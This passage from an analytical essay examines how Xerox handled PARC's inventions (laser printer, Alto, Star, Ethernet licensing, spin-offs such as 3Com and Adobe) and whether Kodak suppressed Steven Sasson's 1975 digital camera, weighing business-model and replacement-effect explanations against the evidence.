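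Gladwell defends Xerox by pointing to the printer, arguing that giving away something you don't understand in return for something you do is an unavoidable trade-off. He also says the printer depended on the computer. PARC's researchers wanted to print what they could draw on their screens, so they welcomed the printer's inventor, who had been discouraged at Xerox in Rochester. If Gladwell is right, a lab that worked only on printing might never have produced the 9700.

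That explains why Xerox should have paid for both projects, but not why selling the printer meant giving up the computer. Xerox had money for new businesses in those years. It bought the disk-drive maker Shugart Associates in 1977, a telecommunications company in 1979 and a large insurance group, Crum and Forster, in 1983. Its managers may have had too little time or knowledge of computers, but nobody forced them to choose between the two inventions.

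Some people at PARC thought about markets as well as machines. In 1974, Michael Rothkopf wrote reports for its Analysis Research Group, including one on a method for evaluating projects. *Under the Mike-R-Scope* (Rothkopf, 2000), a column looking back on the lab in the journal Interfaces, cites a forecasting system for nonimpact printers that Rothkopf and two colleagues published in 1980. Nonimpact printers, which include laser printers, make marks without striking the paper. It isn't clear whether Xerox had a comparable forecast for personal computers when it refused the Alto III.

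### Did the laser printer pay for PARC?

Gladwell also claims that the laser printer made billions for Xerox and paid for every other PARC project many times over. Slashdot's review of Michael Hiltzik's history *Dealers of Lightning* likewise says the printer alone paid for all of PARC, and the Computer History Museum's *Laser Printers* puts the earnings in the billions. In 1985, IEEE Spectrum made the narrower claim that profits from the printer had repaid Xerox's investment in PARC's first decade with interest. None of these sources gives the figures behind its claim.

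The most specific figure comes from Xerox, which said in a 2017 press release for the 9700's fortieth anniversary that the printer "routinely generated more than $1 billion in annual revenues". Xerox didn't specify the years, and the figure is revenue, not profit. The company's total revenue rose from $10.1 billion in 1982 to $13.0 billion in 1986, so $1 billion would have been 8% to 10% of the total in those years. That is plausible for a leading product, but the *Fact Book* that gives the totals doesn't list printers separately or give PARC's budget. No public source seems to compare printer profits with PARC's cost.

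If each of PARC's roughly 350 staff cost Xerox $150,000 a year, including equipment and buildings, PARC would have cost $52.5 million a year. A printer with $1 billion in revenue could cover that with a profit margin of just over 5%, but covering it five times over would take a margin of about 26%. So it is easy to believe that the printer paid for PARC, but whether it did so "many times over" depends on a margin that nobody has published.

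Rank Xerox (1984), the joint venture that sold Xerox's products in Europe and elsewhere in the Eastern Hemisphere, reported selling nearly three times as many 9700s in 1983 as in 1982. If sales in other regions grew similarly, much of the money arrived after PARC's first decade.

PARC also wasn't responsible for all the profit. Starkweather had the idea for the laser printer in Rochester, the copier divisions supplied most of the machine, and the tube printer would have earned something if the committee had chosen it. The return on PARC is the difference between what Xerox earned and what it would have earned without the lab, which no accounts record.

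A company can recover the cost of its lab with one product and still lose a great deal by mishandling another, so even a precise figure for what Xerox earned from PARC would not settle the argument about the Alto.

### Would an earlier or cheaper Star have won?

If Xerox had approved the Alto III in 1976, the company might have been selling it by 1978, with very little competition. The first Apple computer had come out as a kit only two years earlier. Xerox also had several years of experience watching ordinary office workers use the Alto, which new computer companies lacked.

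The Alto's price would have been a serious problem. Biegelsen thinks each machine cost perhaps $20,000 in the early 1970s. Many people assumed that executives would never learn to type, and that such a machine was too expensive for a secretary. Biegelsen says the researchers were naive about how hard it is to cut costs, because a manufacturer needs suppliers who can make cheap parts in large numbers. The mouse wasn't ready for a mass market either. David Thornburg, another PARC researcher, remembered a repair room with a shoebox for good mice and a 50-gallon drum for bad ones.

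PARC's researchers weren't moving towards a cheap machine either. The Alto's main successor, the Dorado, was ten times as powerful and so large that Dan Ingalls, who had been able to take his Alto home, said taking a Dorado home was out of the question. The Notetaker was smaller, but it contained a lot of custom engineering, and nobody knows what it would have cost to make in quantity.

Apple's Lisa is the closest thing to a test of whether a cheaper Star would have sold. It had a similar graphical interface and came from a company used to selling personal computers, but it still failed. The Computer History Museum blames its high price and poor performance, not its features. The Macintosh, a smaller and cheaper machine, followed in 1984. This suggests that buyers would accept PARC's ideas once the hardware was cheap enough. In 1981, the hardware for a machine that did everything the Star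 did may still have been too expensive.

Xerox did sell a low-cost personal computer, the 820, announced in June 1981, two months after the Star, but it was an ordinary small computer, not a simpler Star. Bernstein argues that by the time of the Star, customers were already moving away from systems that depended on one company's hardware, towards the IBM PC, Microsoft and Apple. The order is slightly wrong, since the IBM PC came out a few months after the Star, but the trend was real. By 1985 Xerox was selling personal computers that ran Microsoft's MS-DOS operating system.

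A cheaper Star would probably have sold better than the one Xerox offered, but it probably would not have held off IBM and the many companies that wrote software for IBM's machine. It might have had a more modest success at large companies that already used Xerox's copiers and had enough documents to justify a network. Selling a few hundred Alto IIIs to these companies in 1978 might well have lost money, but Xerox would have learned, three years before it priced the Star, what they were willing to pay.

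## Companies founded on PARC technology and the business-model explanation

A business model is how a company creates value for customers and gets paid for it. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom (2002), in *The role of the business model in capturing value from innovation*, argue that a company judges a new technology by its existing business model. Managers consider what an invention would earn if they made, priced and sold it like their present products. They reject it if it would earn very little that way, even though it might earn a great deal under a different business model. The evidence comes from six companies that took technology out of Xerox, and from the copier that had made Xerox rich.

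### The lease that made the Model 914 pay

In the late 1950s a typical office copier sold for $300, not much more than it cost to make. Manufacturers earned most of their profit on the special paper and other supplies. Haloid, the small company that later became Xerox, had developed a copier that worked on plain paper, the Model 914. But each machine cost about $2,000 to make, and its supplies cost about as much per copy as those for other copiers. Haloid asked larger companies to help sell it, and Kodak, General Electric and IBM all declined.

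IBM had asked the consulting firm Arthur D. Little to study the market. The consultants assumed that customers would buy the 914 and then pay for supplies, as they did with other copiers. Few offices would spend thousands of dollars on a machine to make a few hundred copies a month, so the consultants concluded that the 914 "has no future in the office-copying-equipment market".

Haloid launched the copier on its own in September 1959 and leased it instead of selling it. Customers paid $95 a month, which included service and the first 2,000 copies, plus 4 cents for each additional copy. They could cancel with 15 days' notice, so Haloid carried most of the risk.

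The average office copier at the time made 15 to 20 copies a day. A customer who used the 914 that little would have made 300 to 400 copies in a month of 20 working days and paid only the $95. Haloid would have needed about 21 months to recover the cost of building the machine, not counting repairs. Customers actually averaged 2,000 copies a day, or 40,000 a month, for a monthly bill of $1,615. At that rate, Haloid could recover the cost of the machine in less than six weeks. Haloid had revenues of $30 million when it launched the 914. By 1972 the company, renamed Xerox, had revenues of $2.5 billion.

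John Seely Brown, who later ran PARC, thinks the consultants went wrong because they compared the copier with carbon paper. Carbon paper made copies while someone typed the original, so the consultants estimated demand from the number of originals (Brown, 1997, *Changing the Game of Corporate Research*). They didn't expect people to pass copies on to colleagues who would copy them again. The lease let offices discover this use without risking much money.

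Because Xerox earned money on each copy, its managers wanted faster machines that rarely broke down and had little interest in slow ones. David Kearns, a later chief executive, described the copies a slow machine failed to make as "money plucked out of our pocket". Japanese manufacturers entered the market with slower copiers, which they priced and distributed differently. Xerox's share of copier installations fell from 80% to 13%, according to Kearns's memoir, which Chesbrough cites in *Graceful Exits and Missed Opportunities*. The business model can't explain all of this decline, because a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission had forced Xerox to license its copier patents to competitors.

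Judging new products by an old success is often sensible, because no company can investigate every idea and managers who share a rough idea of what makes money can work together more easily. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom argue that the habit also makes them miss opportunities. This problem differs from the replacement effect, an incumbent's weaker incentive to sell something that displaces profits it already earns. An office network was unlikely to take many sales from Xerox's copiers, but a manager used to charging by the copy might still see no way to make money from it.

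### Why Xerox licensed Ethernet for $1,000

Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, left PARC in January 1979 because he was tired of waiting for Xerox to decide what to do with it. According to Computer Weekly, Gordon Bell of Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), then the world's second-largest computer company, asked him the next month to design a network. Metcalfe refused, partly out of loyalty to Xerox and partly because he had already designed the best network he knew how to make. Instead, he and Bell wrote to Xerox to propose that DEC and Xerox make their products compatible over Ethernet. The chip maker Intel soon joined them.

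Xerox gave Metcalfe a non-exclusive licence to its four Ethernet patents for a single payment of $1,000, so it could still license them to others. His new company, 3Com, later became worth billions of dollars, which makes the fee look like a terrible mistake.

But Xerox offered DEC and Intel the same price, and it wanted commitments from them that were more useful than their money. David Liddle, who led the work for Xerox, recalls in History of Computer Communications' *DIX (Digital Equipment Corporation, Intel, and Xerox)* that Intel had to manufacture Ethernet chips and DEC had to make a low-cost transceiver (the device that connects a computer to the network cable). All three companies had to support Ethernet in their future products. Peter McColough, the head of Xerox, thought it was a great idea. Xerox used many DEC computers and wanted its printers and workstations to work with them.

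Liddle told a panel, reported in Network Computing's *Metcalfe*, that the licence also required all companies' Ethernet products to work together. A high fee might have driven DEC and Intel to another network, making Ethernet worth much less to everyone, including 3Com. So 3Com's later value is a poor measure of what Xerox lost by charging too little.

Chesbrough and Rosenbloom criticise Xerox more narrowly, for considering what the licence would do for its own printers and workstations but placing little or no value on other possible uses of Ethernet. Xerox could have asked Metcalfe for shares in 3Com, for example. The idea would have been familiar to the company, whose 1979 stake in Apple cost $1 million and was eventually worth $50 million.

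### Six companies and how they made money

By the late 1970s Xerox did almost everything itself. It designed and built complete copier systems, sold them to large organisations through its own sales force, and sent its own technicians to repair them. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom compared this business model with those of six spin-offs.

| Spin-off | Technology | First plan | What it ended up selling | Result |
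|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3Com (1979) | Ethernet | Network equipment, sold by its own staff | Network cards for personal computers, sold by independent resellers | Worth about $17 billion in June 2000 |
| Adobe (1983) | PostScript | Complete publishing systems | Software licences for computer and printer makers | Worth about $15 billion in June 2000 |
| SynOptics (1985) | Faster Ethernet | Complete fibre-optic networks | Equipment for cables that customers already had, sold by resellers | Prospered |
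| Documentum (1990) | Document management | Software for computers that customers already had | No major change | Worth over $300 million when it went public in 1996 |
| Metaphor (1982) | Database searches | Complete systems, sold by its own staff | No major change | IBM bought it in 1991 for less than investors had put in |
| LiveWorks (1992) | Electronic whiteboard | Complete systems, sold partly by Xerox's staff | No major change | Closed in 1997 after losing tens of millions of dollars |

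Metcalfe expected 3Com to have its own sales force, as most computer companies then did. But after leaving Xerox, he and his wife had compiled a directory of companies that sold office networks, and hundreds of people bought it for $125 each. He learned from this work how many independent sellers already existed, and 3Com used them instead of hiring its own salespeople.

**Adobe** grew out of a disagreement at Xerox over Interpress, a language PARC had developed for Xerox workstations to send Xerox printers instructions for drawing pages. John Warnock and Charles Geschke wanted to make it an open standard for any company's computers and printers. Robert Adams, the head of Xerox's printing division, could not see how Xerox would make money by giving it away. After more than a year of debate, Warnock and Geschke left to found Adobe, where they developed PostScript, a similar language that describes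 letters mathematically so that a printer can draw them at any size.

Adams may well have been right about Xerox, as Chesbrough and Rosenbloom admit. Xerox made its money from complete systems, and an open standard would have helped its competitors sell theirs. Warnock and Geschke also planned at first to sell complete publishing systems, and In-plant Impressions reports that they considered building large printers. Bell, who had taught Geschke in graduate school, advised them against making the whole system. Then Steve Jobs of Apple asked to buy only the software. They refused, but he later offered to license it. Adobe therefore owed its business model largely to Jobs's persistence, and unlike Xerox it had no existing business to fall back on if it turned him down.

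The founders of SynOptics, Andy Ludwick and Ron Schmidt, wanted to run Ethernet over optical fibre. Schmidt had also experimented with the copper cables that many companies had already installed for IBM networks, but they realised how important this was only after they had left PARC. Customers could have a faster network without paying for new cables. Xerox would have had little reason to sell such a product, because its main use was to improve IBM's networks.

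Xerox recruited Documentum's founders, Howard Shao and John Newton, from outside PARC to find technology there that they could turn into a business. *The Determinants of Corporate Venture Capital Success* (Gompers and Lerner, 2000) reports that Xerox had worked on document management for more than a decade without selling a product. Shao spent his first six months studying the market and reading old business plans, several of them over 300 pages long. The plans proposed software for mainframes, which many organisations were replacing with networks of personal computers. He and Newton designed their product to run on equipment that customers already owned.

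Liddle left Xerox too, and founded Metaphor with Donald Massaro in 1982. Their product let office workers search a company's databases without asking a programmer to write a report. They sold the software with their own hardware, much as Xerox would have done. LiveWorks made a whiteboard that could send whatever people wrote on it to a board in another office. It was expensive to make, and sales peaked at just over $14 million. Mark Myers, then Xerox's chief technical officer, admitted that Xerox had expected to work out the business side after the whiteboard went on sale. LiveWorks didn't consider licensing the technology to other manufacturers until near the end of the company's life.

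### How strong is the business-model explanation?

Chesbrough and Rosenbloom selected the six companies in the table from a list of 35, so the pattern may not hold for the rest. They wanted a variety of business models and results, and included four companies that had become valuable and two that had borrowed heavily from Xerox's business model. Testing the explanation would require counting how many of the 35 changed their model and failed, and how many kept Xerox's model and succeeded. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom say that some companies tried a new model and failed, but not how many. They also warn against calling a business model good merely because the company succeeded, and describe their conclusion as a conjecture.

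The products changed along with the business models. SynOptics moved from fibre to copper. Documentum threw away all of PARC's document management code and wrote its program from scratch, so we can't infer much from its success about what PARC's own software would have earned under a better business model. Using Xerox's sales force worked well for Documentum and badly for LiveWorks.

Liddle rejects the business-model explanation for his own company, Metaphor. He says that in 1982 there were no standards to build on and no market for packaged software, so Metaphor had to make the whole system and needed a knowledgeable sales force to explain it. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom reply that Adobe started at about the same time, also without standards, and found a way to sell only software. But Adobe's software could go into a printer that another company built, while Metaphor needed a computer with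 a graphical interface on every customer's desk, and very few offices had one.

Liddle probably also knew about the alternatives, since he had just negotiated the Ethernet agreement, one of the most open arrangements in the computer industry at the time. His defence is persuasive for 1982, but Metaphor stayed independent until 1991. By then many offices had personal computers that could display graphics, and his defence doesn't explain why the company had not switched to selling software for them.

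Brown has another explanation for Xerox's trouble with the Star, the office workstation it announced in 1981. He blames the way customers bought equipment. He estimates that a customer had to spend a quarter of a million dollars on a few workstations, a network and the machines that stored and printed files, for a way of working that did not yet exist. Apple's Macintosh cost a couple of thousand dollars, so trying one was much less risky.

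Xerox had faced the same problem with the 914 and solved it by leasing, but it initially offered the Star for sale. It kept the copier's direct sales force and closed system but left out the cheap trial that had persuaded offices to take the copier. The Star's failure could be blamed either on Xerox copying its old business model or on its leaving out the most important part of that model. Because the business-model explanation fits both accounts, it does little to help predict which inventions a company will mishandle.

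The market values are the most striking numbers in the comparison but also the least reliable, partly because they date from near the peak of a boom in technology shares. In June 2000, 3Com was worth about $17 billion and Adobe $15 billion, while Xerox was worth only $13 billion. Much of 3Com's value also had nothing to do with Ethernet, because it still owned most of Palm, a maker of handheld computers that it had acquired as part of another company. 3Com distributed those shares to its own shareholders the following month, and in 2010 Hewlett-Packard bought what was left of 3Com for about $2.7 billion.

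Adobe's market value passed $300 billion in 2021, while Xerox's fell below $1 billion in 2025. But by 2021 Adobe earned its money mainly from products such as Photoshop, so most of that value can't be credited to the language its founders had worked on at PARC.

### Xerox's policies towards its spin-offs

Chesbrough counted 35 companies that spun off from Xerox's research centres between 1979 and 1998. He included only new companies whose technology Xerox had worked on for at least a year, so the count leaves out Apple and other established companies that hired PARC researchers.

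In *Graceful Exits and Missed Opportunities*, Chesbrough disputes the idea that Xerox simply let its technology leave. Xerox did little to control the departures at first, but soon began making individual deals. It later set up a venture capital fund, and finally sorted the new companies and kept only those that fitted its strategy. He concludes that Xerox used spin-offs to leave fields it considered marginal, and gave up much of what its research in them might have earned. He based much of this history on interviews and tried to confirm each account with a second person, though he concedes that some selective memory and bias remain.

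The fund, Xerox Technology Ventures, began with $30 million. The book *Fumbling the Future* had stung Kearns, and he asked a task force to prevent another such failure. The task force considered suing employees who left with Xerox technology, but California's courts gave employers little protection, and lawsuits might have discouraged good researchers from joining. Investing in the people who wanted to leave seemed better to the task force. Xerox put Adams, who had refused to open up Interpress, in charge of the fund.

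Adams and his two partners could invest up to $2 million at a time without asking Xerox and received 20% of the profits. They usually hired chief executives from outside. Tech Monitor reported around 1993 that the fund had set up 14 companies. Eleven were still operating, two had closed and Xerox had taken one back.

Gompers and Lerner estimate that the fund gained $219 million between 1988 and 1996, of which Xerox should have received at least $175 million. That gave Xerox a return of at least 56% a year, compared with an average of 13.7% for independent venture funds that began in 1989. Much of the gain came from Documentum. Xerox owned more than 30% of the company, which Chesbrough and Rosenbloom value at $323 million after its first day of trading, so the stake was worth about $100 million.

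The fund may also have helped internal transfer. Some observers said that more risky projects were getting money through Xerox's usual channels, where they had often struggled, apparently because managers feared that the fund would back them and they would succeed. Xerox nevertheless closed the fund in 1996, well before its planned ten years were up. Its replacement kept control of new companies, tied them more closely to Xerox's divisions and gave their managers less independence.

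Chesbrough later became known for recommending "open innovation", in which companies make more use of outside ideas and let others take their unused inventions to market. Trott objects in *Open Innovation* that this gives companies a false choice between being open and closed. Xerox fits that objection quite well, since it licensed Ethernet to other companies but within a few years refused to license Interpress.

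### What all 35 companies have in common, and what they don't

The full list allows a better test than the six cases. *The governance and performance of Xerox's technology spin-off companies* (Chesbrough, 2003) found that spin-offs performed better financially when venture capital investors held a larger share of board seats. They performed worse when a Xerox insider was chief executive or when Xerox's initial stake was larger. Chesbrough attributes the link with Xerox's stake to how Xerox managed these companies, not to its ownership as such. His interviews suggested that spin-offs under Xerox's management looked for customers and uses close to Xerox's own business, while those with outside investors looked more widely.

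These associations fit the business-model explanation, but they could also arise if venture capitalists were good at choosing companies. Suppose there are ten promising spin-offs, which succeed 60% of the time, and ten weak ones, which succeed 20% of the time, no matter who runs them. If venture capitalists back eight of the promising companies and two of the weak ones, 52% of their companies will succeed, compared with 28% of the others. The investors would appear to have nearly doubled the chance of success, even if they did nothing useful after choosing the companies.

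Xerox's own choices could have had a similar effect. In the last years of the study, Xerox kept the companies that fitted its strategy, and some of these may have had few possible customers outside its usual market. A company founded in 1997 also had much less time to grow than 3Com or Adobe, which benefited from the rapid spread of personal computers.

Gompers and Lerner's evidence supports a somewhat different view. The fund's best results came from companies such as Documentum and Document Sciences, whose products were close to Xerox's main document business. In a database of more than 30,000 venture investments, most unrelated to Xerox, companies with corporate investors did at least as well as those with independent investors, especially when their business was close to the corporate investor's.

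Being close to the parent's business could both help and hurt. Documentum benefited from Xerox's customers and Xerox's knowledge of their problems, but it did not require those customers to buy a complete system from Xerox.

About a year after Documentum started, Xerox created an internal division called XSoft, which competed with Documentum in document management software. XSoft had the same parent and could draw on the same research, but its financial results were far smaller than Documentum's, and by 1995 it had sold many of its businesses. The two had different managers and products, so their business models may not explain the whole difference. But XSoft's failure makes it harder to argue that Documentum succeeded only because Xerox had picked an easy market for it.

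## Kodak's digital camera and research that threatens the main business

A camera without film was a far more direct threat to Kodak than an office network was to Xerox. Kodak once made 90% of US film sales, according to Fortune (2015). Steven Sasson, a Kodak engineer, built a filmless camera in 1975. In the popular version, his managers hid it to protect film sales, and Kodak went bankrupt in 2012 as a result.

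That version relies on the replacement effect, which is real but doesn't always give a company a good reason to wait.

### When old profits discourage a new product

The economist Kenneth Arrow described the effect in 1962. Suppose a company earns 100 a year from a product that nobody else can make. A new product would earn 120 a year and make the old one worthless. The company would gain only 20 a year by introducing it, while an entrant with no old product to lose would gain the full 120. If development costs the equivalent of 50 a year, the entrant will go ahead and the company won't, even if its managers are competent.

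This assumes that the incumbent keeps its profit of 100 if it does nothing. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery replied in 1982 that a rival may introduce the new product anyway. If the rival's entry would cut the incumbent's profit to 30, and the incumbent can prevent it by moving first, perhaps with a patent, then moving first is worth 120 minus 30, or 90.

| | Profit if the incumbent waits | Profit if it adopts first | Gain from adopting |
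|---|---|---|---|
| No rival would enter | 100 | 120 | 20 |
| A rival would enter | 30 | 120 | 90 |

The patent may then be worth more to the incumbent than to the rival. If the rival had to share the market and earned only 60, it would pay at most 60 for the patent, while the incumbent would pay up to 90. The incumbent is paying to avoid competition, because two companies that compete on price usually earn less between them than one earns alone.

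So the decision depends on how likely the incumbent thinks entry is. If its managers put the chance of a rival entering at *p*, they expect to earn 100 – 70*p* by waiting, and 20 + 70*p* more than that by adopting first. Development costs 50, so they should adopt first if *p* is above about 43%.

They also need to guess when the rival will come. At an interest rate of 10%, saving 70 in one year, 25 years from now, is worth about 6.5 today. A manager who is certain that the old product will die can still be right to wait, as long as the company can catch up later.

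The reply also assumes that the new product is at least as profitable as the old one. If the new product would earn 20 instead of 120, and a rival's entry would leave the old product earning 30, the incumbent should stay with the old product. It should switch once the old product's profit falls below 20, but by then it will be a much smaller company whatever it does.

### A camera the size of a toaster

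Sasson joined Kodak in 1973 and worked in the research laboratory of its Apparatus Division, which dealt with cameras and other equipment. Unlike PARC's researchers, he worked near the people who made the products. A production line for movie cameras ran on the floor below.

According to PetaPixel's *How Steve Sasson Invented the Digital Camera*, Sasson's supervisor, Gareth Lloyd, let him choose between modeling exposure control for movie cameras and finding out whether a charge-coupled device (CCD) had any practical use. A CCD is a chip that turns light into electric charge. Bell Labs had developed the technology in 1969, and Fairchild Semiconductor was selling a version with 100 rows of 100 light-sensitive points.

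Sasson and several technicians spent about a year building a camera around it. They took the lens from a bin of used movie-camera parts and added a cassette recorder, 16 batteries and about half a dozen circuit boards. The camera weighed 8 pounds. A picture had 10,000 pixels in 16 shades of grey, or about 5,000 bytes. The exposure lasted a twentieth of a second, but recording the picture on the cassette took 23 seconds. A separate playback unit took another 23 seconds to display it on a television, as The Spokesman-Review's *Digital, delayed* reports.

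Marsh, in *How the Digital Camera Transformed Our Concept of History*, dates the first portrait to 12 December 1975. It showed the dark hair of Joy Marshall, a lab technician, but her face came out as static. Sasson had reversed the order of the four digits that recorded each pixel's brightness. Black was four zeros and white was four ones, which read the same in either direction, so only the greys were wrong. He corrected the order by swapping some wires.

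Sasson showed the camera to groups of Kodak managers throughout 1976. He photographed people in the room, moved the cassette to the playback unit and waited for their faces to appear on the television. The demonstration was called "Film-less Photography", which Sasson admits in *We Had No Idea* was a very insensitive title. He had no answers when the managers asked why anyone would want to look at pictures on a television, how people would store them, and what an electronic photo album would look like.

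They also asked when consumers could have such a camera. Sasson called Kodak's research labs to ask how many pixels would match 110 film, the worst consumer format he could think of. The answer was one million, or two million for colour. He needed 200 times as many pixels as he had, or between seven and eight doublings. Using Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years, he estimated that it would take 15 to 20 years.

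The best-known account of the reaction is in Bend Bulletin's *At Kodak, some old things are new again* (2008), where Sasson sums it up as "that's cute — but don't tell anyone about it". Three years earlier, he had given the Associated Press a milder account, saying the camera "met with a lot of curiosity, some annoyance". Some people had quietly told him that they expected it to happen, but not for a long time. Both versions come from Sasson, some 30 years after the meetings, and he may have made the reaction sound harsher as he retold the story.

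### Did Kodak suppress the camera?

A company suppresses an invention if it could sell it profitably but holds it back to protect something else. It lacks a profitable use for the invention if it can't make a version that enough people would buy for more than it costs. The product stays in the lab in either case, so knowing that Kodak didn't sell Sasson's camera isn't enough to tell which one happened.

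Companies with no film business to protect offer a better test. Sony showed a prototype electronic camera, the Mavica, in August 1981. It had 28 times as many pixels as Sasson's, and Sony expected to charge about $660. According to *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2025), poor image quality, high costs and work on an industry standard delayed the camera for six years, and it cost $4,000 when it reached the United States in 1987. Canon had put an electronic camera on sale in 1986 for $2,595, with a printer that cost another $6,500. *Popular Photography* compared the prints to photographs on low-quality newsprint.

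If Sony could not sell a cheap electronic camera to families in the 1980s, Kodak could not have sold one in 1976. Kodak's managers said that customers had no interest in viewing photographs on a television, that the resolution was low and that the camera would cost too much. These reasons are enough to explain the decision not to pursue the camera without the replacement effect, though the managers may well have welcomed them.

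Sasson says Kodak disclosed nothing about the prototype until 2001, apart from the patent. But the patent was public, so from December 1978 any competitor could read how the camera worked. Snopes also considers it an oversimplification to say that Kodak hid the invention, since the camera wasn't ready, had no real market and led to further work.

In 1972 Kodak assigned 22 researchers to develop its own electronic sensors, and they had a working one in 1979. Two years later Kodak used it in a $110,000 movie camera that took more than 2,000 pictures a second, for engineers studying fast machinery. Marsh writes that Kodak mothballed its digital camera project and went back to digital cameras only after Sony's demonstration, which may be true of Sasson's camera but not of the sensor research behind it.

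Vinokurova and Kapoor (2022), in *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey towards Strategic Renewal*, found that Kodak predicted as early as 1978 that digital technology would replace film in the 2000s. Digital cameras first outsold film cameras in 2002. With such an accurate forecast and at least 20 years to prepare, Kodak had a strong case for continuing the research and waiting to sell the product, which is roughly what it did.

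It is more reasonable to suspect Kodak of suppressing the digital camera in the late 1980s. By 1986 it had a sensor with 1.4 million pixels, enough for a small print about as sharp as one from film, so its staff could no longer object that a digital camera took unusable pictures. In 1987 Kodak introduced a range of equipment for storing, displaying and transmitting electronic pictures, but it never sold the camera it had developed. Business Insider's *This man invented the digital camera in 1975* describes how Kodak's marketing staff resisted a digital single-lens reflex camera in 1989.

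The Photo CD, which went on sale in 1992, also looks like an attempt to protect film, because customers still had to take their pictures on film. The photo lab then returned the negatives along with a compact disc of high-resolution scans. But Kodak's managers also had an honest argument that film took better pictures. In the 1980s, consumer electronic cameras still had fewer than 400,000 pixels, while 80% of the film cameras in use had cost less than $50 and took pictures equivalent to more than 2 million pixels.

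Any delay to the professional camera probably cost Kodak little. Kodak began selling one, the DCS, in 1991 for $20,000 to $25,000 and had sold 974 by the end of 1994, bringing in at most about $24 million over four years. The replacement effect probably influenced which digital products Kodak favoured, but it didn't stop the company from developing them.

### Which patents made money

Kodak probably did not receive substantial sums from Sasson's 1978 patent, though Snopes repeats the common claim that it did. The patent may have covered some other devices, but it expired in 1995, before there was much of a market for digital cameras. Only about 10,000 had been sold anywhere before 1994, and annual sales worldwide did not reach a million until 1999.

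Kodak made a lot of money from later patents. By 2005 it had more than 1,000 on digital imaging. When it took Samsung and LG to the U.S. International Trade Commission over their camera phones, it relied on patents 5,493,335 and 6,292,218 rather than Sasson's patent, number 4,131,919 (U.S. International Trade Commission, 2010). LG settled in December 2009, and Samsung agreed to pay soon afterwards.

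Kodak reported $838 million in revenue from three patent and licensing deals in its annual report for 2010. According to a Kodak filing from the same year, $550 million of this came from a single, non-recurring deal. So the research brought in a lot of money, mostly from companies that put cameras in phones. But Kodak could not count on another such payment the next year, and it still had factories and pensions to pay for.

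### Leading the market and losing money

Kodak spent heavily on digital photography long before it had many customers for it. In 1992, the securities analyst Ty Govatos estimated that Kodak had operating losses of $200 million to $400 million a year from what he called its "10-year panic in electronic photography." At that rate, the losses would have totaled $2 billion to $4 billion over the decade. Some investors were urging Kodak to spend less on it.

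In 1994 Kodak made one of the first successful consumer digital cameras, the QuickTake 100, which Apple sold under its own name. Customers bought 80,000 in the first year. *Business Week* reviewed one of Kodak's own mass-market digital cameras in 1999 and preferred its picture quality to Sony's and Fujifilm's, though The Spokesman-Review's article dates the first of these cameras from 2001. Kodak had the largest share of the American digital camera market in 2004 and 2005.

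Kodak's digital business had only broken even in 2003, and leading the market brought far smaller profits than film had.

In *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, Willy Shih, who ran Kodak's consumer digital division, blames the technology itself for the company's decline. Making colour film meant coating a moving plastic sheet with up to 24 chemical layers, at 300 feet a minute and in total darkness. Only Fujifilm and the European company Agfa-Gevaert could seriously compete. A digital camera consists of parts that suppliers will sell to anyone, so a good engineer could build one without a century of experience. Hundreds of companies entered the business, and prices fell.

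Kodak also had to shrink the film business without wrecking it. Film spoils on the shelf, so the company couldn't make ten years' supply at once. When annual sales of one type fell below a single production batch, Kodak could make shorter runs at a higher cost per roll, or drop the type and push its users towards digital cameras. Dropping a type barely reduced the cost of running the factories, which the remaining types then had to cover.

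Lucas and Goh (2009), in *Disruptive technology*, put more of the blame on Kodak's people, arguing that its middle managers, culture and rigid bureaucracy prevented a fast response even though the company kept changing its chief executive. They use the term "core rigidities" for skills and habits that once made a company strong but later make it hard to change. Middle managers who had spent their careers on a physical, chemical product could not learn to "think digitally".

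Lucas and Goh build on Clayton Christensen's theory of disruptive technologies, in which established companies neglect an invention because it first appeals to their least profitable customers. That part of the theory doesn't fit Kodak very well, because its first digital customers were factories, newspapers and professional photographers, some of whom paid more than $20,000 for a camera.

Shih has a personal reason to resist the criticism, since it covers his own time in charge. He joined only in 1997, and Stephen Waybright, who spent most of the years from 1983 to 1997 in digital imaging at Kodak, commented under Shih's article that the years to look at were those before Shih arrived. Shih does describe film managers who felt entitled to jobs in the digital division or tried to control how it sold its products. So he agrees with Lucas and Goh on more than a reader would expect from their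 conclusions.

Lucas and Goh differ from Shih on whether moving faster would have saved the company. Slow management can explain why Kodak lost time in the 1990s, but it doesn't easily explain why Kodak earned so little once it had the leading market share, or why Panasonic and Sony, which had no film business, lost their advantage in televisions when those too could be assembled from standard parts. Shih's explanation is stronger on this point. Lucas and Goh also wrote before the bankruptcy, when it was still possible to hope that better management would turn the market share into profit.

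### Could anything have replaced film?

Kodak's founder, George Eastman, wrote that "every camera is good for at least twenty spools of film". Kodak made cameras cheaply so that people would keep buying film, much as Gillette later did with razors and blades.

Suppose a family shoots ten rolls of film a year and Kodak makes a profit of $3 on each, including the paper for the prints, or $150 over five years. The family then buys a $300 Kodak digital camera and keeps it for five years, which earns Kodak $15 at a 5% profit margin. In this made-up case, Kodak would lose 90% of its profit even if every one of its film customers bought its digital camera.

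Adopting digital cameras first would have made little difference for Kodak. In Gilbert and Newbery's model, an incumbent gains by keeping rivals out, but Kodak couldn't do that because anyone could buy the parts. Its patents brought in fees but didn't give it a monopoly on digital cameras.

Ink was a more promising replacement. Printing digital photographs uses ink, and in 2000 analysts at Lehman Brothers noted that ink cartridges were among the few products with profit margins as high as film's. Kodak hired Antonio Perez from Hewlett-Packard and made him chief executive in 2005. In 2007 it launched its own home printers against the established makers Hewlett-Packard, Canon and Epson. Apple introduced the iPhone the same year, and people soon began showing each other photographs on their phones instead of printing them.

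Kodak bought the inkjet company Mead Digital Systems in 1983, introduced the first portable inkjet printer a year later, sold the business in 1993 and bought it back in 2004. Keeping it might have helped Kodak more than selling digital cameras a few years sooner, because people print office documents as well as photos. That is a guess, since Kodak would still have had to beat Hewlett-Packard.

Kodak ran out of cash while paying for both its printer business and the closing down of film, and it filed for bankruptcy in January 2012. By then, smartphones had also taken much of the market for separate cameras.

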